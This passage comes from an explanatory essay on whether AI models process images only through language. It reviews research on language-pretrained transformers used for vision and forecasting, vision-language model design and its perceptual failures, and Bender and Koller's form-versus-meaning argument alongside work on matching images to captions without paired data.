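| CIFAR-10, grey pixels | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

Freezing the layers lowers accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 by more than 10 points. When every weight can change, starting from text-trained weights makes no difference on that task, but it does help when the input is a long row of pixels. The results still support the claim that text-trained weights can be a good starting point for some other data.

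### A piece of a language model inside a ViT

In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023), Pang, Xie and colleagues added the last layer of the language model LLaMA-7B after the layers of an ordinary ViT. They trained the ViT from scratch on ImageNet and kept the LLaMA layer frozen. Two new linear layers converted the vectors to LLaMA's size and back. The researchers also removed the mask that stops a language model from using later tokens.

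The extra layer raised the accuracy of a small ViT from 80.1% to 80.7%, and that of ViT-Base from 80.6% to 81.7%. It also helped slightly with recognising actions in video and with predicting the paths of cars, where there is nothing verbal to know. For the small ViT, Pang and colleagues tried some alternatives:

| What they added to the small ViT | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.1% |
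| The new linear layers without the LLaMA layer | 80.4% |
| A frozen LLaMA layer | 80.7% |
| A LLaMA layer that trained along with the rest | 78.9% |
| A layer of the same design with random weights, trained with the rest | 76.9% |

Half of the gain comes from the new linear layers. The other half is 0.3 points, or 150 photographs out of 50,000, and repeated training runs of a ViT can differ by that much by chance. The random layer isn't a fair control, because it was trained and LLaMA's was frozen. Training hurt LLaMA's own layer as well, apparently through overfitting, so the 76.9% may mostly show that adding a very large trainable layer hurts a small ViT.

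The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because they appeared on several different tasks. Pang and colleagues think the frozen layer acts as a filter that strengthens the tokens carrying useful information. In their ViTs with a LLaMA layer, the strongest activations did follow the outline of the main object more closely. The effect also depended on the size of the language model. In shorter training runs, layers from OPT models with 125 or 350 million weights lowered accuracy by almost 4 points, while one from a model with 6.7 billion weights raised it by 1 point.

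More recent work mostly lets the text-trained weights change. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, gave GPT-2 a new patch embedding and trained it on ImageNet. It reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the same network trained from random weights. Both scores are low for ImageNet, partly because training was short, so longer training might shrink the difference. Luo and Shen also found that freezing some of the language model's layers sometimes worked better than adapting them all.

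In another experiment, they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, so the network could only memorise them. GPT-2 memorised 93.9% of the labels when it started from its text-trained weights, but only 34.2% when it started from random weights. Knowledge about the objects in the images can't help with random labels, so at least part of the benefit must be that text-trained weights are easier to train further.

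### Forecasting without the language model

Removing the language model altogether can be a better control than replacing it with a random network. Tan and colleagues took three forecasting systems built around GPT-2 or LLaMA and tested three simpler versions of each: one without the language model, one with a single new attention layer in its place, and one with a single new transformer layer. They compared errors on 13 datasets using two measures, which gave 26 comparisons per system. At least one simpler version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for one system, 22 for another and 19 for the third. This count favours the simpler versions, which had three chances to win, but the language models also took far more computation to run.

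Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, blame such results on small datasets. They trained on 55 collections at once, totaling over 8 billion observations, and tested on 17 datasets, seven of which played no part in training. With GPT-2 frozen, text-trained weights beat random ones on all 17, but this is weak evidence because the frozen random network also did worse than no network at all on all 17. The text-trained version had a lower error than both alternatives on 12 of the 17, a real but less consistent advantage. The system also received written descriptions of each dataset, which a model trained on text can presumably use better.

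The benefit may also depend on the task. *MLLM4TS* (2025) reports that a simple attention layer was 2.6% better than a language model at forecasting from the numbers alone, but that the language model was better at classifying time series and spotting anomalies.

If training on text does help a model with columns of numbers, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, think it is because the model learns patterns over time, since text also contains repetition, trends and cycles. They fed Wikipedia text to a frozen language model and trained one linear layer to turn its internal vectors into a curve, with one point per token. The curves resembled 686 different real time series from a bank of 10,000. That number fell to 54 with random weights, and to 4 with random tokens instead of text. When they trained the model to forecast, it reached a given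 error in about a seventh as many steps as a model that started from random weights.

The curves are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the training rewarded the linear layer for matching real series. As forecasts, they beat repeating the last value in only 37% of cases, though often by a large margin. Roger and colleagues themselves say that the language model doesn't help by understanding what a signal means.

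### Brackets instead of words

Training on meaningless patterns also helps, as it should if patterns matter more than meaning. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a ViT-Base on strings of nested brackets such as ([]){}, using 64 kinds of bracket. They hid some of the closing brackets and the network had to fill them in, which requires keeping track of which brackets are still open. This stage used 1% of the training examples. They then replaced the bracket embeddings with a normal patch embedding and trained the network on ImageNet photographs.

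ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. In another test, the network with bracket training matched the ordinary one while using 28% fewer training pictures. Smaller experiments on CIFAR-100 help to explain the gain:

| Preparation of a small ViT | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.5% |
| Nested brackets | 72.0% |
| The same brackets in shuffled order | 67.2% |
| A random string followed by its copy | 66.4% |
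| Nested brackets, then shuffled weights | 69.5% |

Shuffling the brackets removes their nesting and the entire benefit. Most of the benefit also disappears when the weights are shuffled within each layer, even though their sizes stay the same. So the network learned something specific, probably a general way of tracking which elements belong together, even though the brackets had no meaning.

Even that training may be more than a ViT needs. In a follow-up, *Procedural Core*, Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (2026) trained a network with about a million weights on brackets and copied those weights, tile by tile, into a ViT-Base with 85 million. The ViT then reached 79.8% on ImageNet, compared with 77.6% from a random start. But it reached 79.5% when its starting weights came from an existing formula that imitates the attention patterns of trained ViTs and uses no training data. The two methods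 are practically tied, since each had only three runs and results varied by 0.6 or 0.7 points.

Text, brackets and a formula each improve a transformer's ImageNet accuracy by about two points, although the experiments differ too much for an exact comparison. For image classification, text-trained weights could well help mainly by providing a better initialisation, and the words themselves may matter little. The brackets also suppressed the outlier tokens that registers remove, and a separate core trained on brackets improved language models by about 4% on the standard measure of prediction error. These results suggest that the benefit is not specific to either vision or language.

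### What text can teach about the visual world

Better starting weights can't explain everything, because language models also learn facts about how things look. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which models trained on text wrote code that draws objects and scenes. Other researchers then used such drawings to train vision networks, which also worked on real photographs.

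Han and colleagues tested which kinds of text help a language model answer questions about images. They trained more than a hundred language models with 3 billion weights on different mixtures of text, connected each to an image encoder, and trained the pair briefly on pictures with text. Text that describes the visual world helped, but only a little was needed. Code, mathematics and scientific reasoning kept helping until they made up about three quarters of the mixture. The effect on questions that need reasoning was similar with three different encoders, two of which (DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder) had learned without captions. Perception, such as reading a chart or noticing a small object, depended more on the encoder and on the later training with pictures.

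This makes sense if the language model supplies the reasoning and the encoder supplies the picture, but the differences were small. In the search for the best mixture, average scores ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7, and every run used the same random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was luck. Of two larger models trained on a trillion tokens each, the one using the mixture chosen with vision in mind scored 38.6, and the one using the mixture chosen for language scored 37.3. Raising the share of code from none to all increased the proportion of logically sound explanations only from 4.5% to 9.5%.

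The questions and answers were also in words, so better reasoning about text could raise the scores without any improvement in vision. A task without words avoids this problem. *LM4LV* (2024) used a frozen language model to remove noise from pictures, and the same model with random weights failed to produce meaningful images. However, the researchers tried only one set of random weights, and Qiu and colleagues' results show that a frozen random network can do very badly for reasons unrelated to training on text.

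Starting from a language model can even hinder learning from images. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports that when a vision encoder was trained to produce captions, starting from the language model Qwen3-0.6B gave no better visual features than starting from scratch. This is probably because a language model can already predict much of a caption from the preceding words. After "a dog catching a", it can predict "frisbee" without the picture, so training puts less pressure on it to use the image.

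## What happens when an assistant is shown a picture, and does it look?

Most assistants that accept pictures connect an image network to a language model and answer in text, so they are the obvious place to test the claim that AI handles pictures only through language. Like models that learn to write captions, they can often predict an answer from the words alone.

### From photograph to answer

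*Hawkeye* (2026), which presents a model for reading illegible text, lists the parts of the standard design: a vision encoder, a small network called a projector, and a language model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, is built this way, and *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) gives many of its dimensions. Suppose someone uploads a 224-pixel photograph of a cat and asks what colour its collar is:

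1. A program cuts the photograph into 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide.
2. The encoder, a vision transformer with 32 layers, turns them into 256 vectors.
3. The projector joins the four vectors of each 2 by 2 block and passes them through two layers. The result is one vector of 2,048 numbers, the same length as the language model's word embeddings. This leaves 64 vectors for the whole picture.
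4. The language model looks up the embeddings for the question and puts them in one sequence with the 64 picture vectors.
5. Its layers process the sequence, and it predicts the answer one token at a time.

With $x$ for the patches, $V$ for the encoder, $C$ for the projector and $t$ for the embeddings of the question, the language model's input is

$$s = [\,C(V(x));\ t\,]$$

(Some models keep the picture vectors out of the sequence and let the text tokens collect information from them through extra attention layers. The encoder doesn't have to be a ViT either, since Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla put state space models in the same place.)

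No step in this process describes the picture in words. A caption such as "a black cat with a red collar" is about eight tokens long, while the 64 vectors contain 131,072 numbers, nearly as many as the 150,528 brightness values in the photograph. The vectors don't have to match any entry in the vocabulary.

Words appear later, inside the language model. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the vector for one patch of a drawn star through the layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B, using the model's output matrix to find the best-matching token at each layer. For roughly the first 30 layers, the matches were unrelated words such as "and" or "from". Then came "triangle" and "pointed", and at about layer 34, "star". The output matrix was trained to decode only the last layer, so this method can miss meaning in earlier ones, but the result suggests that a word for a familiar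 thing emerges partway through the model's calculations, not before they start.

Training usually happens in stages. According to *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), engineers often freeze the image encoder at first and train the projector so that the projector's output aligns with the text embeddings. They then fine-tune whichever parts the task requires. Training normally measures error only on the answer's tokens, so the model doesn't have to predict details of the picture that the answer doesn't mention.

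### Pictures from the start, and pictures as output

Researchers call this design late fusion, because the language model learns from text alone before it is joined to the encoder. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes early fusion, in which the language model trains on both text and images from the beginning. Meta's Chameleon (2024) turns pictures into numbered codes and predicts the next item in a sequence of codes and pieces of words. The same network can therefore produce pictures as well as text, whereas Apertus 1.5 cannot produce pictures. Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder, so the language model's layers do all the visual processing.

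Early fusion doesn't guarantee that a model uses pictures well. *Anchored, Not Graded* tests whether models can judge the slant of a surface from its texture. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the raw patch embeddings contained almost no information about slant. The encoder's layers computed it, but the model failed when its language model had to use that information. Three other models, including Chameleon, showed a similar pattern.

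Google's 2023 report on the first Gemini models described them as multimodal from the beginning and able to output images as codes. If this is still true of later versions, Riley's description of Gemini as a model of language at its core is at best incomplete. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights, full architecture or training data of their leading models. Outsiders can test these models' answers but can't examine their internal vectors, so nearly all the evidence about where a failure arises comes from open models.

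### Answering without the picture

A picture can enter the model as vectors and still have little effect on the answer. The simplest way to test this is to leave the picture out. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) asked leading models questions about pictures that hadn't been attached. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease much more often than it answered "normal".

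They also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer this way. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on the questions from a collection of chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

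This is a serious problem for the benchmarks, but it isn't good evidence that models ignore pictures when they have them, since accuracy rose when the images were included. Part of the mirage score is luck. If a model gets 60% of four-option questions right with the images, guessing without them would give it a mirage score of 25/60, or 42%. The rest can come from medical knowledge, clues in the wording or test questions that leaked into the training data. The text-only model's success shows that a model can answer those X-ray questions without the images, but it doesn't show how a model with an image encoder answers them.

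To remove questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark developers usually tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy was lower with this instruction than when they left out the image without comment, so the method misses some of these questions.

### A puma with five legs

Altered pictures are a better test because background knowledge leads to the wrong answer. Vo and colleagues used image generators to make 91 pictures of animals with an extra leg, such as a five-legged puma or a three-legged chicken, and asked "How many legs does this animal have?" They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar things. The five models they tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered pictures, the models got 2.12% of the leg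 counts right and averaged 17.05% across all seven kinds of picture. About three quarters of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered version.

Language is part of the cause. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the altered picture, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) similarly reports that many models give the same answer about a visual illusion after a change to the picture that should reverse that answer.

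But a model that answers "four" for the puma has used the picture. The question mentions only "this animal", so the model had to recognise a four-legged species from the pixels to give the standard number, though it didn't count the legs. The background also contributed to wrong answers, since removing it raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%.

The models also made this kind of mistake when no text could have taught them the expected answer. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a pattern, except in one cell. Accuracy on that cell was 22%, and more than half of the wrong answers followed the pattern. So the models rely on what is usual, whether they learned it from text, from photographs or from the rest of the picture.

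People did much better on these tests, scoring between about 45% and 96% with limited time. A linear probe on encoder output was 95.26% accurate, so the encoders did not cause the errors in leg counts. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36%, about twice the score of general models.

### Encoders that do better than the whole model

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) had already found this gap between encoders and answers on much simpler pictures. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues asked four commercial models whether two circles overlapped, how often two lines crossed, or which letter of a word had a ring around it. The average score was 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 77.84%. The title is an exaggeration, since most models did far better when the shapes were further apart, and some were close to perfect. The study assumed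 people would score 100% and didn't test them. In two small open models, probes solved the circle and line tasks from the encoder's output with at least 99.47% accuracy.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematic. They took four image encoders that the developers had kept frozen while building a vision-language model around each one. They then gave each task to the encoder alone and to the whole model. To match a point in one photograph with one of four points in another, for example, they picked the candidate whose patch vector was most similar, while the whole model had to answer A, B, C or D. They also ran the whole model with a blank picture. These are the results with DINOv2 as the encoder:

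| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer? | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Painting in the same style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |

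The encoder's output contained enough information to do far better than the whole model, which scored below chance on the matching tasks. A model can score below chance if it prefers certain answer letters regardless of the picture, and the models' choices were distributed much as they were with a blank picture. Fu and colleagues could still solve the tasks with vectors from inside the language model, so the information hadn't been lost on the way. They then gave each part the same amount of extra training, and for most tasks training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the projector.

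The comparison slightly favors the encoder. For the matching tasks, the researchers supplied the exact locations of the marked points when testing the encoder, whereas the whole model first had to find small letters in the picture. Fine-tuning the language model increased its attention to those letters and points, so the whole model probably had some trouble locating them. For the depth task, the encoder had a decoder with its own training. Neither advantage seems large enough to explain a drop from 82% to 17%.

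Other studies of open models mostly agree that the language side is the weak point:

- Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, traced whether a model's internal vectors contained the object in question and its correct colour, material or shape. They estimate that the evidence was there in 84.4% of the errors made by a LLaVA model and 70.0% of those made by a Qwen model, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.
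- Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, raised accuracy in four families of models without any training, by highlighting the regions that the deeper layers already attended to.
- *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) blames the language model for errors in counting and in naming fine-grained categories, but finds that the encoders themselves fail to capture how objects are arranged.

That last result shows that the answer depends on the task. Colour is easier for an encoder than spatial arrangement, so nobody should apply the 84.4% to every kind of error. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is missing, because it may be in a form the probe can't use.

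"The language model" is also a slightly misleading name for the part that fails, because it does some of the visual processing. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the information needed to outline objects builds up through the first two thirds of its layers and then drops steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues interfered with attention in models that use CLIP encoders and found that the language model could largely compensate when the picture vectors held less information about their surroundings.

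### Things without names

Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a model names what is in the picture and then reasons with the names, which works badly for anything that has no name. Their explanation is the best evidence I know of for the view that the model relies mainly on language.

In one test, models had to match points on pairs of objects. Some points had a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others didn't, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. When Qwen3-VL-8B could reason step by step, it matched 65.3% of the points with names and 47.9% of those without. Comparing the model's internal vectors directly would have matched 68.6% and 61.6%, so most of the information was available in both cases.

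The effect was much larger with drawn shapes, where the model had to pick which of four shapes matched a reference. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.7% with common shapes such as stars and circles, but 57.1% with random squiggles. Reasoning in words lowered the squiggle score to 37.7%, apparently because the model invented misleading descriptions. Comparing the model's internal vectors gave 86.1%.

If missing names are the problem, teaching the model some names should help. Shahgir and colleagues taught the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B a name for each squiggle, using single pictures so that it didn't practise comparing shapes. In a separate experiment, they trained it on the matching task itself and then tested it on new squiggles:

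| Extra training for Qwen3-VL-2B | Accuracy at matching squiggles |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| Random strings as names, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% |
| Human names, such as "John" | 70.2% |
| Names of ordinary objects, such as "cup" | 86.0% |
| Matching other squiggles, without names | 98.7% |

After learning the names, the model reasoned along the lines of "REF is a brick and Choice D is a brick". Someone who thinks assistants work through language would predict this.

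In the last row, however, the model matched nearly all of the new squiggles even though it had no names for them. Its score also rose from 34.2% to 99.4% on simple mazes, a kind of shape that wasn't in its training, though only to 62.8% on the most complex ones. A thousand pairs of pictures were enough to teach it to compare shapes directly. So the usual training leads the model to rely on names, but the architecture doesn't require it to.

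The detour through names may also explain why many vision-language models recall facts less well from a picture than their language models do from text. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report this gap in *Too Late to Recall* and argue that the model has to work out what the picture shows before it can retrieve a fact about it. If the name appears late, as in Gemma 3, few layers are left to retrieve the fact.

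### Puzzles for small children

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles of the kind found in children's books and development tests, chosen to need as little language as possible. Sixteen adults took the whole test. The table shows their scores and those of three commercial models, overall and for some of the 22 types of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
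|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following lines through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Completing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| All 388 puzzles | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with children. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old, while Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school and did only 20 of the puzzles, so these age comparisons are a rough guide, much less reliable than the comparison with adults.

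Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they reduce shapes to words. In their examples, a model describes the edges of a puzzle piece at length and picks the wrong piece, or loses track of a line at a crossing while describing the route. This explanation fits the results with squiggles, but a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached an answer. If words were the only obstacle, image generators should do well on such puzzles, because they can draw the solution. On 280 adapted puzzles, the best of three generators, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three solved any mazes. The two tests have different formats and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but it's clear that drawing the answer didn't solve the problem.

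### The newest models

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than all the models in these experiments, so none of the scores above apply to them. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that two recent predecessors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, could consistently solve many image problems that the best models of 2025 could not. Gemini models could not do so consistently, and the article said that even the two leaders had "geometric reasoning capabilities on par with young children".

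Roboflow, which sells computer vision tools, breaks down Fable 5's score from the same month in *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*. The model passed all 14 tasks on understanding objects and 15 of 19 on spatial understanding, but only 3 of 10 on counting. Vo and colleagues found the same pattern of strong recognition and weak counting, though ten counting tasks is a very small sample. Fable 5 came tenth with 74.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed six more tasks, so this test and Understanding AI's put different companies ahead. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 83.4% on Roboflow's test, second among 63 models, while Fable 5.1 scored 74.7%, almost the same as Fable 5.

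OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. That is impressive reasoning, but it isn't clear evidence about vision, because the games use small grids of coloured cells, which a program can pass to a model as numbers.

In a more relevant demonstration by Anthropic, Fable 5 played through the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, while earlier models had needed extra tools and game data such as maps, according to The Decoder. Fable 5's training data must have included a lot about such a popular game, which would help it decide where to go next. But its character's position at a given moment wasn't in any walkthrough, so it had to get that from the screen.

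## Does handling images answer the charge of manipulating form without meaning?

When an assistant finds a character's position in a screenshot, it uses information that wasn't in any text. A critic can reply that a screenshot is only another pattern of numbers, and that rearranging pixels gives a system no more connection to the world than rearranging words does. Whether this reply works depends on what "form" and "meaning" are, and Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, the best-known statement of the charge, defines both.

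### The octopus and the photographs

By form, Bender and Koller mean any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, movements of the mouth or the pixels in a digital picture of text. By meaning, they mean the relation between these forms and something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to get across, then meaning is

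$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is an intent that a speaker can use it to evoke. Understanding is getting from $e$ to $i$. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window, which is outside language. A system that learns only by predicting text is given the expressions but never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation between them, however much text it gets.

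They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything. If someone showed it several objects, it couldn't even pick out the one a word refers to.

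The bear example has not held up as a prediction about chatbots. GPT-2 answered the bear question with "You're not going to get away with this!", while current assistants give sensible advice. But they train on more than raw text, and the web has plenty of advice about bears, so a good answer doesn't show that a system has connected the word "bear" with the animal.

A less famous test in the same paper concerns vision more directly. Suppose a system learns from English text and a huge collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then shows it a new photograph and asks, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller say the test is obviously unfair, and that this is their point. Anyone who knows English can answer, so the training data must lack something that English speakers have.

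They also say that a system could conceivably learn meaning if training adds "grounding data of some kind" to the text, to the extent that the data represent what people intend to communicate. They mention photographs as an example and call this line of research exciting.

So training on pictures with captions falls outside their argument. An assistant that counts the jumping dogs correctly doesn't refute them, because it learned from pairs of pictures and text. By their own standard, though, it has probably learned some meaning if it used the picture to answer, which assistants don't always do. They say a system that knows the meaning of a language can answer questions about things in pictures. Their argument doesn't cover a plain vision transformer either, because a photograph of a dog isn't a realization of language. Calling its pixels "form" would require a further argument.

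### Matching words to pictures without pairs

Their argument does cover the unpaired case, and researchers have since tested it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect some success. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Photographs and sentences come from the same world. If cats look more like dogs than aeroplanes in photographs, and people also write about cats and dogs in similar ways, then a vision model and a language model should both represent cats as closer to dogs than to aeroplanes.

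They prove a version of this for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. There, certain learning methods arrive at vectors whose similarity, up to a constant, is

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 4% and both in 2%, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.004 = 5 and the similarity is 1.6. That number depends on how often dogs and leads go together, so pictures and text should give the same result. Huh and colleagues infer that language models would get some grounding in the visual world even without paired data, which Bender and Koller say is impossible.

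Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs and sentences don't correspond one to one. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse. To measure how far real vision and language models agree, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement and chance is about 0.01, and they left open whether that is a lot.

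This test needs the pairs to measure agreement. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to work out the pairs from the arrangement alone. They averaged the image vectors for each class of object and the text vectors for each class name, then looked for the assignment $\pi$ of names to classes that makes the distances agree best:

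$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{i,j} \left(X_{ij} - Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the distance between classes $i$ and $j$ in the pictures, and $Y$ contains the distances between names. As an invented example, suppose three groups of photographs have distances of 0.3 between groups 1 and 2, 0.9 between 1 and 3, and 0.7 between 2 and 3. In the text, "cat" and "dog" are 0.2 apart, "cat" and "plane" 0.8, and "dog" and "plane" 0.6. If group 1 is "cat", group 2 "dog" and group 3 "plane", every distance is off by 0.1 and the squared errors add up to 0.03, counting each pair once. Swapping "cat" and "dog" raises the total to 0.11, and the other four assignments are worse, so in this example the distances alone give the right names.

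With ten classes, a computer can try all of the roughly 3.6 million possible assignments. With DINOv2, which was trained without captions, the method named 80% of the classes correctly on CIFAR-10 and 100% on a similar, higher-resolution collection. Guessing would get 10%. These results relied on knowing which pictures belonged to the same class. When Schnaus and colleagues had a program group the pictures by similarity instead, the best combination of models classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy also fell as the number of classes grew, and for the larger tests the researchers picked sets of classes on which the two kinds of model agreed well.

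Later work matched individual pictures to individual captions, without any classes. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) first sort the pictures and the captions into 30 clusters each and match the clusters by their arrangement. This gives a rough way to rotate one space onto the other. The program then alternates between pairing pictures with their closest captions and adjusting the rotation to fit those pairs. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improve on this by combining seven vision models and three text models before looking for the rotation. The table gives the number of captions out of 1,000 that each method would rank above the right one, on average, for pictures from COCO:

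| Method | Picture-caption pairs used to fit it | Wrong captions ranked above the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 500 |
| Schnaus and colleagues (2026), one vision and one text model | none | 154 |
| Yin and colleagues, one vision and one text model | none | 146 |
| Yin and colleagues, ten models combined | none | 10 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.6 |

Combining the models also made the method much more reliable. The search failed in 68 of 105 runs with one vision model and one text model, but never with all ten combined. Naming what is in a picture remained difficult, though. Average accuracy on ten classification tests rose from 10.9% to 19.6%, compared with about 3% for guessing.

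These experiments are easier than Bender and Koller's test in one important way, because the texts were captions that people wrote while looking at photographs. The captions therefore describe visible scenes, in much the same proportions as the pictures show them, whereas ordinary English text is largely about other things. Yin and colleagues made sure that no picture used for fitting had its own caption among the texts, but they used paired examples while developing the method. Schnaus and colleagues also got a rough match with pictures and captions from two different collections, so the match doesn't depend on both coming from the same source.

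*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026), however, reports that three methods that used no known pairs did little better than chance on another collection of captioned photographs, and concludes that a handful is necessary. One of the three used the same kind of alternating search. It may have lacked a good starting point, since Schnaus and colleagues found that random ones were of little use.

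### How much do the two kinds of model share?

Several researchers have argued that vision and language models agree less than Huh and colleagues suggested. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise just because models have longer vectors or more layers to compare. They shuffled the pairs many times to see how unrelated data would score, then corrected for that. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the models still agreed to a significant degree on which items are neighbours.

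*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose and a language model can find a caption about the same make of car, but these are rarely the same item. When each model's ten nearest neighbours were compared, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but only about one picture in twelve has a neighbour in common. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in similarly large collections. When the nearest 1% of the collection counted as neighbours, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same at every size. The two kinds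 of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

They also found that recent language models no longer agree more with vision models as they get better at reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, blame this partly on the captions. With careful captions written by people, they found a clear correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with DINOv3 (r = 0.66). The correlation was nearly as strong when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' quality seems to matter, not their length. They found no significant correlation between agreement and mathematical ability. But they too used samples of 1,024 pictures, so their results don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

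Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, think that larger models won't close the gap. They tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", which hold in a model if

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}} = v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{woman}}$$

If this holds for one model's vectors but not for the other's, no linear map can convert the first set exactly into the second. Text models had the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, while vision models, using average vectors of pictures, did so less than 45% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the gap to the data, because pictures and text contain different information. Photographs of Paris, for example, don't show that it is a capital. Their proof rules out only an exact conversion, though, and Yin and colleagues used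 an approximate one that placed the right caption in the top 1% on average.

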